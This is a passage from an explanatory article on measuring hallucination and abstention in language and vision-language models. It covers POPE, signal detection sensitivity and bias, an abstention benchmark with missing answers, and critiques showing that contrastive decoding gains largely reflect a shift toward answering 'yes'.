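| Told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Answer compared with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passages compared with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

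General caution explains much more of the first memory check's result than the second's, although the two look equally good in the first column. The first check withheld about 68% of the answers that the ordinary prompt gave with false passages and 58% of those it gave with supporting ones. The second withheld 66% and 31%. These percentages are approximate because Setiawan could falsify passages for only about half the questions.

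### Adding the missing answer

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changes the answer options instead of the documents. Its 194 multiple-choice questions are based on findings in Arctic research papers. One version of each question offers the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so a model should abstain. The model should switch to the correct answer when it is added back.

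Eight models answered both versions three times. The table shows how often five of them abstained.

| Model | Answer present | Answer absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |

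The average difference across all eight models was 5.05 points. After a correction for testing eight models, only the differences for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained nearly as often when the answer was present as when it was missing. It abstained more than Claude Fable 5.1 when the answer was missing, so a test with only unanswerable questions would rank Claude Sonnet 5 higher.

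The benchmark's overall accuracy score counts correct answers and justified abstentions. A program that always abstained would score 50%, and only ChatGPT Astra did better, with 54%.

Judging by its scores, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the correct option about 52% of the time when that option was available. When it was removed, the model nearly always chose a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of its correct choices were probably lucky, since random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time. The wording may also have mattered, because "I abstain from answering" means something different from "none of these is correct". Automated checks, not Arctic scientists, verified the questions, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

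### Yes-or-no questions about images

Many tests of image models keep the picture the same and vary the question. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original test used 500 COCO photographs and asked about three present and three absent objects in each. Its three versions choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from those that usually appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest, because a model that assumes every laptop comes with a keyboard will wrongly answer "yes" when the keyboard is missing. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended form with 27,000 questions on three image collections.

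Each POPE answer is a single word, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out objects, as it can with caption precision. The answers also tend to agree with the captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions.

But a model can still favour one answer. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% to 99% of the questions, and MultiModal-GPT to practically all of them. POPE's main score is F1, and a program that always answers "yes" gets 67%. LLaVA's F1 of 67% to 69% therefore shows almost no ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

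### Sensitivity and response bias

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the tendency to say "yes". A *hit* is a "yes" when an object is present, and a *false alarm* is a "yes" when it is absent. The theory assumes that each picture provides some amount of evidence for the object, and that the observer says "yes" when this amount exceeds a threshold. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains that a stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms.

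*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the evidence for present and absent objects lies. The *criterion*, c, measures response bias, meaning how strict the threshold is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say "yes".

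Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 present and 100 absent objects.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 80% | 78% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

Model A answers "yes" 120 times and is right 90 times, while Model B answers "yes" 80 times and is right 70 times. B's precision is 12.5 points higher and A has the higher F1, although the models are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. A change in bias toward answering "yes" can therefore, on its own, raise one score and lower the other.

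*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that strong steering of InternVL3-8B cut its hallucination rate to 6% but also cut its recall from 94% to 78%. The paper calls this an over-correction towards "no".

The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) therefore adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With that correction, a model that answers "yes" to everything gets a d′ of zero when there are equal numbers of present and absent objects.

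*FearCaut-Qwen* classifies a change as one of bias alone if the criterion (c) moves by more than 0.10 and sensitivity (d′) by no more than 0.10. That limit on d′ may be too tight for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%, which should affect only bias. The criterion shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A small difference in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at telling cases apart.

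### Moving a worker in the picture

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) combined edited images with a check for bias. Two models judged 355 pairs of construction scenes that differed in whether a worker stood near an excavator or far from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% of the pairs and InternVL3.5-8B did so in 73%, so their scores did respond to distance. Yet Qwen called 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. Removing the worker cut Qwen's rate of hazard warnings to 11%. For both models, the presence of a worker affected the score more than the worker's distance did.

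A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but would also miss real hazards. Zhou therefore compared methods at the same hit rate. Making Qwen's decision depend on its internal representation of the distance raised the share of safe scenes it judged safe from 36% to 58%. That was better than changing the threshold, so the gain wasn't just a shift in bias.

### The case against contrastive decoding

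*Contrastive decoding* is a family of methods for reducing hallucination without retraining. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with an input meant to encourage hallucination. VCD's second input, as in the caption tests, is a distorted image. ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the parts of the image that seem least useful. The method then adjusts the score of each possible next word:

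new score = normal score + α × (normal score − score with the altered input).

Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores a model gives to words when the image is distorted, in order to penalise words it favours without clear visual evidence. But Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" more often when the image was distorted. The subtraction therefore pushes the model towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

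They compared the real methods with two sham ones that can't improve a model's vision. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on POPE's random questions about COCO images. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, which is possible because half the questions ask about objects that are in the image.

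| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| Sham instruction | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.7 |
| Sham change of close answers | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.7 |

VCD improved accuracy because the model had been answering "yes" too rarely. It also made the model report absent objects almost four times as often, which is the error it was designed to prevent. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. The sham method, which changes close answers, was more accurate than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three COCO question types.

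Yin and colleagues also criticise a rule that these methods use when they pick words at random according to their probabilities. The rule excludes any word whose probability is less than a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely word's. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes", the wrong answer, 8.8%. Random picking would sometimes produce "yes", but the rule excludes it because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. This makes the method behave like *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely word.

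The rule alone raised accuracy on the GQA questions by 1.2 to 1.6 points. It accounts for about 70% of VCD's average gain, and VCD did better than the rule alone in all nine comparisons. The text of the paper puts the rule's improvement at about 2.5% and attributes nearly all of contrastive decoding's gain to it, but the paper's results support neither claim.

### Replies and further controls

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by other researchers, supports the main criticism. On 9,000 POPE questions, they found that VCD pushed LLaVA-1.5-7B further towards "yes" for 96.5% of the absent objects the model had wrongly reported. They then replaced VCD's adjustment with its average, so that every question had the same number added to its score for "yes". Accuracy was 86.5% with this constant,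 compared with 85.0% for VCD and 85.5% for greedy decoding. A constant can't contain information about any particular image, so VCD's adjustments to individual answers were making its results worse.

SID is a less clear case. It pushed the model towards "yes" on both present and absent objects, which Bendre and colleagues count against it. But the push was about twice as strong for present objects, which could help separate the two. Its average adjustment also beat the full method, by 86.4% to 85.9%, which is better evidence against SID.

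In captions, greedy decoding lowered LLaVA's per-caption CHAIR from 57.4% to 50.0%, while VCD left it at 57.2%. Replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise gave 51.4%. Like the adapter trained on randomly chosen attention heads, this control tests whether the specific change matters. These CHAIR scores are reported without recall, so they don't show whether the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

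*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) adopts one of these controls and reports that its decoding method still improves POPE and CHAIR scores under greedy decoding. This rules out less random word choice as the source of the gain, but not a change in bias. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method changes to wrong ones.

### More attention to the image

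A better POPE score may not carry over to harder questions about the same picture. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) increased LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image in the same way as PAI. As they strengthened the effect, F1 on POPE rose steadily, by 3.11 points in total. The score on Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, improved at mild settings but returned to about its starting value at stronger ones.

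The extra attention may have helped the model find objects without helping it work out how they were related. A model can recognise a man, a cake and candles without knowing whether the man is blowing the candles out. Part of the POPE gain could also come from the model saying "yes" more often, since F1 rewards that. Hit and false-alarm rates would show how much of the gain came from this.

### What these tests miss

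Edited evidence can look unnatural. Of 200 of Setiawan's falsified passages that were checked, 13% were broken, usually because the replacement was the wrong kind of thing. A model might decline to answer because the text is odd, even if it isn't uncertain about the fact. Setiawan suggests a similar explanation for models' greater caution on HotpotQA, where a false name often disrupts a chain of connected facts. Leaving out the broken passages didn't change the main result. A useful control would make an equally noticeable edit that doesn't affect the answer and check that the model's answer stays the same.

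Models can also answer from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model used the passage if the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. Asking the question without documents first helps identify these cases. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 32.7% of the Natural Questions items in the false-passage test without documents, compared with an average of 12% for all three models. Memory also complicates the results when the passage is false, because a model that still gives the true answer may be ignoring the passage or may have good reason to reject it.

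POPE has a similar problem with familiar scenes. Li and colleagues note that the training data for early image models came largely from COCO, which also supplied the test photographs. A model may therefore have learned which objects usually appear together in COCO scenes. The adversarial questions catch false assumptions about such pairings, but a "yes" based on a correct assumption still counts as correct.

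Wrong labels can make a model seem to ignore evidence that it used correctly. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested whether models falsely described objects as made of steel. The measured false-alarm rate was 45.5%, but 18 of the 20 false alarms involved objects that did look metallic. If these doubtful cases are not counted as false alarms, the rate falls to 4.5%.
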